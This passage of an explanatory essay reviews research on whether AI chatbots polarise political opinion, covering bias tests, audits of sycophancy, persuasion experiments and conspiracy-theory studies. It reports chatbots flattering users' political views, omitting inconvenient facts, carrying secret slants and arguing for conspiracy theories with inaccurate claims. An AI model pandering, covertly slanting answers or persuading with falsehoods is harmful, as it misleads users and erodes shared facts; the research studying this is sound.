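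Advertising could strengthen that incentive, because a company that sells advertisements earns more when people stay longer. In January 2026 OpenAI announced it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for Americans on its free and cheapest paid plans, and the test began the following month. It said the advertisements would be separate from the answers, would not influence them and would not appear beside conversations about politics. Anthropic responded that its chatbot, Claude, would stay free of advertising.

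OpenAI's rules address the danger of an advertiser buying a favourable answer. They don't remove the incentive to keep users talking, which would affect every conversation and, if it shaped chatbots' answers, would drive people apart. But advertisers also dislike controversy, and their money might instead push chatbots towards bland answers that offend nobody, as it did with network television. Those answers would bring people together around a cautious consensus.

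Page (2026) argues in *AI and democracy* that chatbots could strengthen citizens by letting them check politicians' claims and compare them with past statements. But this depends on competition and transparency limiting AI companies' influence over the answers.

### How companies measure even-handedness

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published tests of political bias. OpenAI's test, described in October 2025, has about 500 prompts, ranging from neutral questions to angry ones from the left or right. A language model grades the answers for faults such as covering only one side or stating a political opinion as the chatbot's own. In a statement quoted by Miller, a Fox News reporter, OpenAI says that fewer than 0.01 percent of responses in real use show detectable bias and that newer models show even less.

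That 0.01 percent may be more significant than it sounds, because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a hundred is political, 0.01 percent of all responses would be 1 percent of the political ones. Brookings also complains that outsiders can't reproduce OpenAI's test.

Anthropic tests models for even-handedness by giving them pairs of opposite requests, such as essays for and against a policy, and checking whether the two answers are equally thorough. It published the prompts so that others could run the test. In its November 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 scored 96, two Claude models scored 95 and 94, GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66.

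Grok 4 got one of the best scores on this test, yet a later version chose Republicans 92 percent of the time for Convovo. The model may have changed in between, but the results are also compatible, because a chatbot can write equally good essays for both sides and still prefer one when it has to choose. A company could therefore report excellent even-handedness while its chatbot favoured the same party with every undecided voter who pressed it for a choice.

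### If each party has its own chatbot

Competing chatbots with different slants would limit any one company's power over opinion. But if Republicans use one and Democrats another, each party could form its own consensus and find the other's incomprehensible.

The effect depends on how strongly people sort themselves:

gap between what the parties hear = difference in their use of a chatbot × difference between the chatbots' answers

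Suppose 60 percent of Republicans and 20 percent of Democrats use Grok, and the rest use ChatGPT. If Grok's answer to a question is a 6 on a ten-point scale and ChatGPT's is a 4, Republicans hear an average of 5.2 and Democrats 4.4. The gap between the parties is 0.8 points, less than half the 2-point gap between the chatbots. If both parties used Grok equally, there would be no gap between them, however much the chatbots' answers differed.

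So far the main evidence of sorting is the partisan split between X users who asked Grok for fact-checks and those who asked Perplexity. Those users asked in public, often in the middle of an argument, and may use a different chatbot in private. Arya and Truth Search were built for conservatives but may not have many users. People also choose chatbots for reasons unrelated to politics, such as price or an employer's subscription. So many people now use chatbots that the most popular ones must have many users from both parties.

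Variety among chatbots protects people from shared mistakes only if they see more than one answer. Someone who consults only one of the five sources that each got one question in ten wrong will still be wrong on one question in ten, even if the other four are right on those questions. She would have to ask a second chatbot, or talk to someone who uses a different one, to find out that an answer needed checking.

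## Whether opposing users get different answers

People who argue that chatbots drive users apart assume that opposing users get very different answers, while those who argue that chatbots spread common facts assume that the differences are rare or mild. Researchers can test this by asking a model the same question repeatedly and changing only the information it has about the person asking.

A chatbot's answers to opposing users can differ in three ways, which many audits mix together. The chatbot may express different opinions, for example on whether a country should admit more migrants. It may select different facts, telling one user what migrants cost the state and the other what they pay in tax. Or it may state the same fact differently, telling only one user plainly that an election was fair.

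### The lean before a user is known

Chatbots that are told nothing about the user usually score left of centre on political questionnaires. In *The political preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political tests to 24 conversational models, and most tests placed most of the models left of centre. In February and March 2026, Danish researchers tested several leading models on statements from Denmark's candidate quizzes. Every model came out at the centre or to the left of it, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers*. Leanings also differ by the model's country of origin. According to PsyPost's summary of *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Western models described figures associated with liberal values more favourably, while Chinese models did so for figures associated with state stability.

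Such scores are a rough guide to what a chatbot does in other tasks. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, 2026) found that a model's position on the questionnaires did not significantly predict its errors in classifying political text. The Danish team also asked chatbots to recommend parties to invented voters, whose opinions came from real candidates. The chatbots recommended three parties far too often, ranging from the far-left Red–Green Alliance to the right-wing Liberal Alliance. Some models never put Venstre, a large centre-right party, first.

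### Telling the model who is asking

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested whether the left-leaning scores that models usually get in political bias audits depend on who seems to be asking. In April 2026 they collected 30,990 answers from six models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. Most of the questions came from Pew surveys, so they could check whether each answer was closer to those of real Democrats or Republicans. They then repeated the 500 questions that divided the parties most, adding one sentence before each, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

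| Who the model was told was asking | Answers closer to Democrats' | Times the model named the Democratic answer as the one the asker wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% | 75% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

The middle column gives the range across the six models. For the conservative user, the share of answers closer to Democrats' fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, and every model's answers ended up closer to Republicans' on most questions. The last column comes from a separate test on the 30 most divisive questions.

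Törnberg and Schimmel calculate that the models moved about eight times as far for the conservative as for the progressive. This ratio is unreliable because the average leftward movement was only 0.010 on their measure, and small changes in a number so close to zero can change the ratio greatly. When they averaged four runs of each question, the leftward movement on a closely related measure was zero. The contrast is smaller in percentage points, with shifts of 28 to 62 points for the conservative and 10 to 17 for the progressive.

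Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the contrast arises because a bare questionnaire isn't neutral. A multiple-choice question about abortion looks like something a researcher would send, and a model trained to please may give the answer it associates with researchers. Survey interviewers have long known that people adjust their answers to whoever is asking. When the models were told to describe the likely asker, 94 percent of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. On this reading, the usual left-leaning score partly reflects an inference about the asker's politics, and a progressive introduction changes little because the model already answers as if the asker leaned left.

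The models may have shifted less for the progressive than for the conservative because they had less room to. They already sided with Democrats on about three-quarters of the questions, which left only 23 to 30 points to move in that direction. They moved very roughly half of that distance for the progressive, and between two-fifths and four-fifths of the much larger distance in the other direction for the conservative. When shifts are measured as a share of the available room, most of the asymmetry disappears.

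Törnberg and Schimmel accept that there is a ceiling and use it to argue against the idea that training has made models resist conservative users. The models that leaned furthest left at the start also moved furthest right for the conservative, with a correlation of 0.80. But with only six models, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 6 times in 100. Part of the correlation is also arithmetic, since a model that starts further left has further to go to reach the same place. More importantly, a ceiling could arise without the model guessing anything about the auditor, because a model that leans left and habitually pleases people would behave the same way.

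Their other results suggest that the guess plays a small part. When the asker was a retiree filling in a postal survey, or an "ordinary American", the answers moved only about 7 percent as far to the right as they did for the conservative Republican. They should have moved further if the lean depended mainly on picturing a left-leaning academic. The models also rated the default asker's politics at 3.9, just below the midpoint of a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). When a model names the Democratic answer as the one the asker wants, it may be repeating the answer it would have given anyway.

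The left lean is mostly real, as Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge, but it is a poor guide to the answers a self-declared conservative will get. The wording of their prompts may exaggerate the difference. Models can take "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request to answer *as* a conservative Republican, and Törnberg and Schimmel think this probably explains some of the shift.

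### Changing a few words

Few people tell a chatbot their politics, though they reveal more through their choice of words. The supplement to *AI Pandering* describes a search of WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 real English-language conversations recorded with users' consent. After searching several hundred thousand of them, the researchers had found only 39 users who called themselves liberal and 3 who called themselves conservative.

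Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, built a test called POLI-SHIFT to measure the effect of such hints. It covers ten topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, though not every topic in every country. Part of it consists of paired questions that differ only in contested terms. One of its pairs of terms is "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", which would give a pair of prompts like this invented one:

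- Should undocumented migrants be able to use public healthcare?
- Should illegal immigrants be able to use public healthcare?

A reversal means the model supported one side of the issue under the first wording and the other side under the second. This happened in 16.9 percent of pairs among seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2 percent among three closed models. Both figures average multiple-choice and written answers. The open-weight models reversed in 24.0 percent of multiple-choice pairs but only 9.8 percent of pairs with written answers, which are closer to ordinary use. The written-answer figure is less certain, ranging from 7.8 to 20.5 percent depending on which language model scored the answers.

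The two terms differ slightly in meaning, since "illegal" draws attention to a broken law. Such wording can also change people's answers to surveys. Immigration, the most familiar example, had the smallest effect of any topic, at 0.28 points on a five-point scale. The war in Gaza and gun control had the largest, at about 1 point each.

Building an assumption into the question moved the answers by 1.14 points on average, compared with 0.74 for changing terms. But the questions with built-in assumptions differed in content as well as tone. One might mention pressure on public services and the other economic growth. Immigration can cause both, so answers that agree with each aren't contradictory.

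Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also gave the models short biographies of users. Stating that the user was liberal or conservative moved the answers in that direction in every model they could analyse. Race, gender, age and education made little difference, which is some reassurance that models don't infer much about politics from demographic details alone.

POLI-SHIFT also gives a reason not to generalise from the asymmetry that Törnberg and Schimmel found. Wording and assumptions from the side that liberal biographies favoured moved answers 0.74 points from those given to neutral survey questions, compared with 0.23 points for wording and assumptions from the other side. Whether chatbots give way more to conservatives evidently depends on the test.

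### Chameleons in Brazil

Most of this research concerns the United States. An early exception, *German Voter Personas Can Radicalize LLM Chatbots via the Echo Chamber Effect*, by Bleick, Feldhus and colleagues, found that biographies of German voters and politicians drew agreeable answers from chatbots. Biographies linked to the far-right Alternative für Deutschland influenced the answers more than others did.

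Soares, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, ran a larger test on Brazilian politics. They wrote 56 pairs of opposing statements on subjects such as welfare, crime and the environment, and had 21 models rate each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A model's score for a pair is its rating of the right-wing statement minus its rating of the left-wing one, so scores run from −4 on the left to 4 on the right. The models rated every statement for a user whose politics were unknown, a left-wing user and a right-wing user, giving 47,376 responses in all.

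The "chameleon index" summarises how far a model's score moves from its starting point for the two kinds of user. It runs from about 0, for a model that gives the same ratings whoever asks, to about 8. All 21 models moved towards the user, and most that started on the left crossed to the right for a right-wing user. Llama 3.1 8B moved least, while Gemma 3 27B and GPT-5 nano were among those that moved most. Larger models moved no more or less than smaller ones. The user's politics made more difference on the economy and crime than on corruption or democratic institutions, where Soares and colleagues suspect that safety training restricts the answers.

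Most models again moved further for right-wing users. Soares and colleagues warn that a flaw in the statements may explain this. If the right-wing statements were harder to accept, perhaps because they were more strongly worded, the models would seem to start on the left and have further to move. Törnberg and Schimmel avoided this problem by comparing their models' answers with real voters' answers to the same questions.

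### Responding to a label or to an argument

A model can respond to what users say about an issue or to the kind of person they seem to be. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested these influences separately and together. The researchers wrote 450 short news items with evidence for both the left and the right, and asked 13 models to comment on them in up to 200 words. Some prompts described the user as a member of one of nine American political groups, some included a first-person opinion with no clue to identity, and some had both. Three language models scored each commentary from −10 (left) to 10 (right).

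Models that responded strongly to a user's political identity tended to respond weakly to the user's stated opinion, and vice versa. Commentary by Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, shifted by an average of 15.8 points between users with left-wing and right-wing identities, but moved slightly away from users who only argued for a position. Llama 3.3 shifted 4.6 points in response to identity and 10.3 in response to opinion. Testing only the response to opinions would have made Kimi look independent of its users' politics.

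When a user supplied both a label and an argument, the effect was about as large as that of the stronger signal alone. Sometimes the label outweighed the argument. When a "committed conservative" argued for a left-wing policy, Kimi's commentary moved 6.9 points to the right, which suited a stereotype of conservatives rather than flattering that user. The three judges agreed less when both signals were present, so individual figures like this one are rough.

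### Agreement over a whole conversation

These tests all measure a single reply, but users can press a chatbot over many turns. In *AI Pandering*, a DeepSeek model played users with five political outlooks and three tones of voice, and argued with ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) and Grok about immigration, vaccines and elections. The simulated users never named their ideology. *AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations.

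That range probably overstates how often a chatbot gave up a position of its own. One measure of agreement relied on the simulated user, which gave a code word when it judged that it had won. Some of the claims it argued for were also easy to accept, such as that people have a right to question official medical advice. When a liberal user argued that American elections are secure, the chatbot was right to agree. The researchers say their simulated users expressed their politics more clearly than real people do, and they treat the results as an upper limit on what happens in ordinary use.

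They therefore looked for the same behaviour in WildChat. They used 60 pairs of partisan terms to score the user and the chatbot in each of 7,674 political conversations from −1 (all liberal terms) to 1 (all conservative terms). They left out conversations in which the user had asked for a particular perspective. When a user's score was 1 point higher, the chatbot's was 0.32 higher on average, and this difference hardly changed when they compared conversations on the same topic.

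This shows that chatbots echo real users' vocabulary, but not that they agree with those users. A reply that uses the words "voter fraud" to explain that there was almost none would still count as conservative. The chatbots in the logs were versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old.

### Different facts, or the same facts told differently

Evidence on the opinions and wording in chatbots' answers is plentiful, but fewer audits have examined which facts users receive. La Banca (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization* that answers in the Brazilian study omitted facts that conflicted with the user's view, though they were not factually incorrect. However, the study's main results come from ratings on a five-point scale, which can't show which facts an answer omitted.

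Fu and colleagues measured omission more directly. They used language models as judges, which marked a commentary for selection bias if it gave one side's facts or arguments and left out the other's. With no information about the user, 9 percent of commentaries had this fault. The share rose to 20 percent when the model writing the commentary was given the user's identity, 28 percent when it was given their opinion and 39 percent when it was given both. Even then, most commentaries covered both sides. The judges' scores for how far a commentary leaned agreed only moderately with human scores.

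Chatbots also recommend different sources to users with different politics. In *AI Pandering*, 60 percent of Grok's recommendations of left-wing news outlets went to the most left-wing of the five simulated users, and 52 percent of its recommendations of right-wing outlets went to the most right-wing. Without tailoring, each user would have received about 20 percent. Similarly, 98 percent of Grok's book recommendations for the left-wing writer Naomi Klein went to the most left-wing user. A tailored news recommendation may matter more than a slanted answer, because someone who follows it could keep reading that outlet for years.

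Some tailoring of facts is useful, since a farmer and a retired teacher who ask about the same tax bill probably want to know different things. Fortune (2025) quotes researchers who analysed 16 million chatbot answers about elections and saw a trade-off between being responsive to users and staying neutral. One of them, Sarah Cen, suggested that a chatbot could start with a fairly generic answer and let the user's questions shape the rest.

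Statements of fact changed least. *AI Pandering* asked the chatbots several factual questions after each simulated conversation. When asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election, ChatGPT said no outright to about 60 to 70 percent of the most right-wing users, compared with more than 85 percent of centrists and liberals. The hedged replies typically acknowledged "concerns" before explaining that investigations had found no evidence. ChatGPT also expressed less confidence in the election's security when talking to conservatives.

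On other subjects, the chatbots' factual answers hardly varied. In virtually every conversation, ChatGPT denied that vaccines do more harm than good, and Grok did so in over 90 percent of conversations with most kinds of user. Both nearly always attributed global warming to human activity. These results fit the convergence view well, since American partisans hold very different beliefs on these subjects. But the team tested only a handful of well-known questions, and a chatbot may be less firm about an obscure claim that its developers have never checked.

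### Newer models and stored memories

Most of these audits used models released in 2024 or 2025. POLI-SHIFT is the most current, and its ten models include Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. These three are lighter models, so the results may not hold for the most capable ones.

In multiple-choice questions, GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9 percent of pairs when only the terms changed, almost as often as the average open-weight model. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini did so in less than 1 percent. Claude still adjusted to biographies, giving liberals and conservatives answers 0.61 points apart, compared with 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.83 to 1.48 for the open-weight models. Gemini answered only 59 percent of the questions that came with a biography, even after several attempts. It failed to answer conservatives more often than liberals, which left conservatives with less information,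 although a refusal isn't a slanted answer.

Memory could matter more than anything a user types on a given day, because a chatbot might apply what it learned in a conversation about church or guns to a later question about taxes. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, used partisan personas to study ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions, and they warn that inferring users' politics can create an echo chamber. The larger audits instead supply information about the user during the test. Fu and colleagues came closest to imitating memory by placing a description of the user in the instructions that precede the conversation. Their results suggest that a stored profile could strongly affect some models even if the user never argues for anything. But a real memory holds scattered details, most of them irrelevant to politics, and might have a weaker effect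 than a focused description.

### Leaning towards the user and still being milder

Under the averaging rule in the *Financial Times* simulation, answers that lean towards each user's views still bring users closer together if the answers differ less than the users' views do. POLI-SHIFT gives a rough idea of where that limit is.

Suppose two hardliners are at opposite ends of the five-point scale, 4 points apart, and two moderates are 1 point apart. Each talks to a chatbot and moves a fifth of the way towards its answer, as assumed in the simulation. Suppose also that the chatbot adjusts its answers to whether a user is liberal or conservative, but not to how strongly the user holds those views.

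| | Distance between hardliners | Distance between moderates |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 | 1 |
| After Claude Haiku 5.5 (answers 0.61 apart) | 3.32 | 0.92 |
| After Qwen 3.6 (answers 1.48 apart) | 3.50 | 1.10 |

Both models bring the hardliners closer together. But Qwen pushes the moderates further apart, because its answers to a moderate liberal and a moderate conservative differ more than the two users' own views did. Two audits of the same chatbot could therefore support opposite conclusions if one covered hardliners and the other covered moderates.

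The case for convergence is weaker if chatbots adapt more to people with stronger opinions. *AI Pandering* found that they do, which would leave those people further apart than the table suggests. Some models also adapt strongly. Kimi's commentaries for left-wing and right-wing users were 15.8 points apart on a 20-point scale. Under the same averaging rule, Kimi would move a left-wing and a right-wing user further apart if they started less than 15.8 points apart.

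## How far a conversation with a chatbot moves opinion

Only experiments with people can show whether a chatbot's answers change anyone's mind, because audits examine only what chatbots write. In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a political statement, talk to a chatbot about it and rate it again. A randomly chosen control group talks to a chatbot about something unrelated, or to no chatbot, and the researchers compare the two groups.

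The results depend heavily on the chatbot's instructions. Most experiments use a chatbot told to argue for one side. Fewer have tested chatbots with a slant that participants don't know about, or chatbots that haven't been told to persuade.

### Chatbots with orders to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. Nearly 77,000 British participants talked to 19 language models about 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. They moved 9.4 points towards the chatbot's side compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Those who had disagreed with the chatbot at the start moved 15.2 points.

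Someone who starts at 25 on the scale and moves 15 points towards full agreement has gone a fifth of the way there. The figure that Burn-Murdoch borrowed from this experiment is therefore reasonable for a chatbot that is trying to persuade.

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the models, their training and their instructions to find out what made them persuasive.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
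|---|---|
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o, of about the same size | 3.5 |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the chatbot to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Tailoring the arguments to the user | 0.4 |

At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and a second model chose one based on its predictions of how far each would shift the person's opinion. The second model had learned to make these predictions from about 56,000 earlier conversations. This method raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, which matched the older version of GPT-4o. A campaign or a foreign government therefore doesn't need the largest models, or the cooperation of the companies that own them,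 to persuade people about as well as a leading chatbot did in 2024.

Tailoring arguments to each user adds little, which is reassuring for those who fear that chatbots will find each voter's psychological weak point. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the user's age, gender, party and reasons for holding an opinion, and no method of using this information added as much as 1 point. Techniques that work for human canvassers also did badly. Moral reframing, which puts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, was less effective than telling the chatbot to be as persuasive as it could.

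The number of factual claims mattered much more. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when instructed to use facts, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Few people could recall that many facts about a randomly chosen policy without preparation. This may help explain why AI was more persuasive than the experts in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which compared it with ordinary people, the best performers in a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions.

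### More claims, and more of them wrong

Most of the models' claims were accurate. A language model with web access, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81 percent of the claims as more accurate than not. But the changes that made models more persuasive usually also made them less accurate. Telling the newer GPT-4o to use facts reduced its share of accurate claims from 78 percent to 62 percent. The newer version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older one.

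Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which six or seven (30 percent) would be inaccurate. The average chatbot made between five and six checkable claims, of which about one (16 percent) was inaccurate.

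The inaccurate claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the team told one model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a psychologist who worked on the experiments, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a chatbot that needs a million facts will "run out of good ones". In principle, a company could limit a chatbot to supportable claims, and it would become less persuasive only because it had fewer claims to make. The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy is still a problem for shared facts even if opinions don't change, because users may remember the wrong figures.

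### Candidates and elections

*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes a companion study in *Nature* that tested whether chatbots could change support for candidates. Two months before the 2024 American election, the researchers randomly assigned more than 2,300 people to talk to a chatbot that promoted either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and measured their support on a 100-point scale before and after. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections, chatbots moved supporters of the opposing side by about 10 points.

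Waldron notes that the shift towards Harris was about four times the effect of advertisements tested in the previous two presidential elections. But Science News reports that the conversations rarely changed how Americans planned to vote. A likely Trump voter could feel slightly warmer towards Harris and still prefer Trump by a wide margin.

The American effect may be smaller because people had already firmly made up their minds about Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports effects of more than 10 points in a further experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. This is consistent with that explanation, since most voters had probably thought little about the subject.

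The chatbots again relied on facts, and became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using any. In all three countries, chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those promoting left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had instructed them to stay factual. A conservative who consulted a chatbot on their own side would therefore be less well informed than a liberal who did the same.

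Part of the change in opinion lasted. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the American effect remained a month later. In the British experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month, though the experiments don't show what happens over a year.

### A slant that users don't know about

A chatbot with a hidden slant could influence people who would resist an open attempt at persuasion. Fisher, Feng and colleagues tested this in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) with 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans. Each talked to a version of GPT-3.5 with secret liberal instructions, secret conservative instructions or, in the control group, neither.

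In one task, participants asked a conservative, liberal or neutral chatbot about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. Most used the chatbot like a search engine, and about 81 percent began by asking what the subject was. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot came to support conservative proposals more than Democrats who used the neutral one, and Republicans who used the liberal chatbot came to support them less than Republicans who used the neutral one. On proposals that liberals usually support, the neutral chatbot moved members of both parties to the left, and the liberal one moved them no further.

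In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. After talking to the conservative chatbot, Democrats cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. Participants who noticed a bias moved about as much as those who didn't. The study had only about 50 people of each party per chatbot, so the size of these shifts is uncertain. Fisher and colleagues also measured opinions only straight after the conversations, and participants had little reason to defend their choices because the budget was invented.

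A larger and more recent test used a milder slant. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, paid about 2,900 American voters to discuss social media with a chatbot they had been using for several weeks. The chatbot had secret instructions to present social media favourably to some of them, and it gave the rest a balanced account. The slant made opinions of social media more favourable by 0.168 standard deviations. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101, or 60 percent of the original effect.

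These experiments support the fear that whoever writes a chatbot's instructions can influence its users. But participants had to discuss the chosen subject, and a company can't make its users do that.

### Ordinary answers

A chatbot can influence people even when nobody intends it to. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026), Shu, Karell and colleagues had 1,912 Americans read summaries of two historical events, the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led to departments of ethnic studies. A comparison group read Wikipedia's account, and another group read one by GPT-4o, which had been told only to act as a historian and teacher. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. Participants then gave their opinions on related questions, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative)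 to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summaries that participants read | Average opinion |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, instructed to take a conservative perspective | 3.36 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, no political instructions | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, instructed to take a liberal perspective | 3.67 |

The ordinary GPT-4o summaries moved opinion by 0.1 points compared with Wikipedia, about half as far as the deliberately liberal ones. That is 2.5 percent of the scale, and the shift was not statistically significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. The comparison shows that two accurate accounts of the same events can leave people with slightly different political opinions, depending on what each account emphasises. It doesn't establish which source is slanted, because an opinion formed after reading Wikipedia isn't a neutral standard.

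Karell said in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* that such modest effects could compound in people who often ask chatbots for facts. The experiment tested only one sitting, and participants read a text instead of asking questions. A conversation might have more effect, since the British participants' opinions moved further when they could talk to the chatbot, or less, because a user can ask what the other side thought. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people with opposite leanings ended up closer together after talking with an ordinary chatbot.

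### Correcting false beliefs, and planting them

Persuasion can also help people agree about facts. In 2024 the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people to tell a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. The chatbot then argued against their particular reasons. Belief fell by about a fifth on average and had not recovered two months later. This surprised many psychologists, who had thought that such beliefs met emotional needs and would resist evidence. According to a review that Velez and colleagues cite, AI conversations in nine trials have since lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. Waldron adds that the method works even when people think they are talking to a human expert, so it doesn't depend on special respect for machines.

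Old conspiracy theories are the easiest to rebut because people have spent decades collecting evidence against them. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested chatbot debunking within days of two attacks, the attempt to kill Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Participants who suspected a conspiracy talked to a chatbot about it, talked to one about an unrelated subject, or read a list of the known facts. Compared with the unrelated conversations, the debunking conversations lowered belief by 7.0 points after the attack on Trump and 7.5 after the killing of Kirk. They also lowered belief by about 6 points more than the list of facts did. The team found no reliable difference between Democrats and Republicans.

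So little was known about Trump's attacker that the chatbot often had no evidence to offer. It relied more on reminding people that an unanswered question is not proof of a plot. These reminders seem to have been less effective than evidence, although the studies measured belief in different theories and can't be compared exactly.

The follow-ups had mixed results. After a second attempt on Trump's life, two months after the first, participants who had gone through the debunking conversation had about half the odds of the others of thinking that the truth about it would stay hidden from most people. After a mass shooting at a Michigan church, however, participants who had gone through the debunking conversation in the Kirk experiment were just as likely as the control groups to suspect a conspiracy, though they believed slightly less in conspiracy theories generally. Both follow-ups tested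 whether scepticism spread to new events, not whether the original belief returned.

The same method can make people believe a conspiracy theory. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each named a theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued for or against it. The figures below are changes in belief on a 100-point scale. The study had no control group without a persuasive conversation, because belief had barely changed in such groups in earlier experiments.

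| Chatbot | Change after it argued for the theory | Change after it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When the chatbot was allowed to lie, it was not reliably better, on average, at persuading people of the truth than of falsehoods. Participants who heard arguments for a theory rated the chatbot as more informative than those who heard arguments against it. But very large changes of opinion were more often toward the truth. With GPT-4o without safeguards, 16 percent of people moved at least 40 points when it argued against a theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued for one.

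Telling chatbots to be accurate removed about two-thirds of the increase in belief and hardly weakened the debunking. In about 15 percent of conversations, a chatbot with this instruction declined to promote the theory, and often talked the user out of it. Even without the instruction, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory when told to support it, and belief fell by 14 points. But accuracy doesn't fully protect users, because chatbots also made theories more believable by selecting true but suggestive facts. Fact-checkers can't flag a misleading argument if each statement in it is correct.

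At the end, in a second conversation, the chatbot told people that it had misled them and rebutted its false claims. In the experiment with the unprotected GPT-4o, this brought belief to 5.8 points below its starting level. That is encouraging, but in ordinary life a chatbot that has misled someone won't correct itself minutes later. The researchers had a duty to correct the false beliefs at once, so they couldn't measure how long those beliefs would have lasted.

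Chatbots also seem to spread belief in a theory less easily than disbelief. When four newer chatbots argued against theories, the share of people willing to post in support of one fell by 23.9 percentage points. Arguments in favour raised that share by at most 8.8 points, which was not statistically significant. The posts were hypothetical, but people may be more careful about supporting a theory in public than about suspecting in private that it is true.

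Burn-Murdoch found that mainstream chatbots almost never endorse conspiracy theories on their own, so most people who ask about one will hear arguments against it. This evidence suggests that chatbots move people towards agreement on facts, as long as companies keep them from endorsing such theories.

### Why persuasion need not polarise

As with Fox News, the effect of persuasive chatbots on polarisation depends on whom they persuade. Suppose the Greens average 70 and the Blues 30 on a 100-point scale of support for a carbon tax, and they then talk to chatbots that argue for or against it.

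| Chatbots that the parties use | Greens | Blues | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| One chatbot argues for the tax and moves everyone 10 points | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| One chatbot argues for the tax, moving Greens 4 points and Blues 15 | 74 | 45 | 29 |
| Each party picks a chatbot that agrees with it, and moves 10 points | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Each party picks a chatbot that agrees with it, and moves 4 points | 74 | 26 | 48 |

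If one chatbot shifts everyone's views by the same amount in the same direction, public opinion changes but the gap between the parties does not. The gap narrows if the chatbot moves opponents of its position more than supporters. If each party picks a chatbot that favours its own side, the same amount of persuasion widens the gap.

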